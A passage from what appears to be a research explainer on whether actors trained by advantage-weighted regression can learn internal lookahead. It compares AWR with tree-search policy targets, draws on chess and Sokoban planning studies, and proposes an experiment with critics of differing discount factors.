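Suppose "invest" and "take" start with equal probabilities, their optimal values are 8.1 and 2, and β = λ = 1. AWR's target then gives "invest" a probability of 0.998, and the search's target gives it 0.92. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), a later paper on the same search method, also notes that the visit shares approach this kind of solution as the number of simulations grows.

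Two other differences may matter more for what the network learns. Leela's target gives a probability for every legal move, while AWR usually has only one recorded action per state, which makes AWR's solution harder to fit. Leela's policy also shares most of its network with an output that is trained to predict the result of the game. Some of the look-ahead may therefore have developed because it improves that prediction, and an actor with a separate critic would lack that training signal.

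The Sokoban agents are less similar because they learned from their own attempts by an ordinary policy gradient, and their networks also predict values. They also have a memory, so training can change what the network stores at one step to improve an action a few steps later. An actor that processes each recorded state separately has no such connection.

No published study appears to have looked for planning inside an actor trained by AWR, IQL or a similar method. The chess results suggest that such an actor could plausibly learn to look ahead, given a capable enough network and data where rules of thumb often fail. Lookahead would be less likely in a simple walking task, where the current joint positions largely determine a good action.

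A direct test would be to train the Sokoban network by AWR on recorded games, once with a far-sighted critic and once with a critic whose discount factor is zero. Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions could then be repeated on both actors. If only the first actor formed plans, the far-sighted weights would be the likely cause. A third actor, trained by plain imitation on the same games, would show whether planning can form without the weights, because predicting a skilled player's next move may require working out where the player intends to push the boxes.
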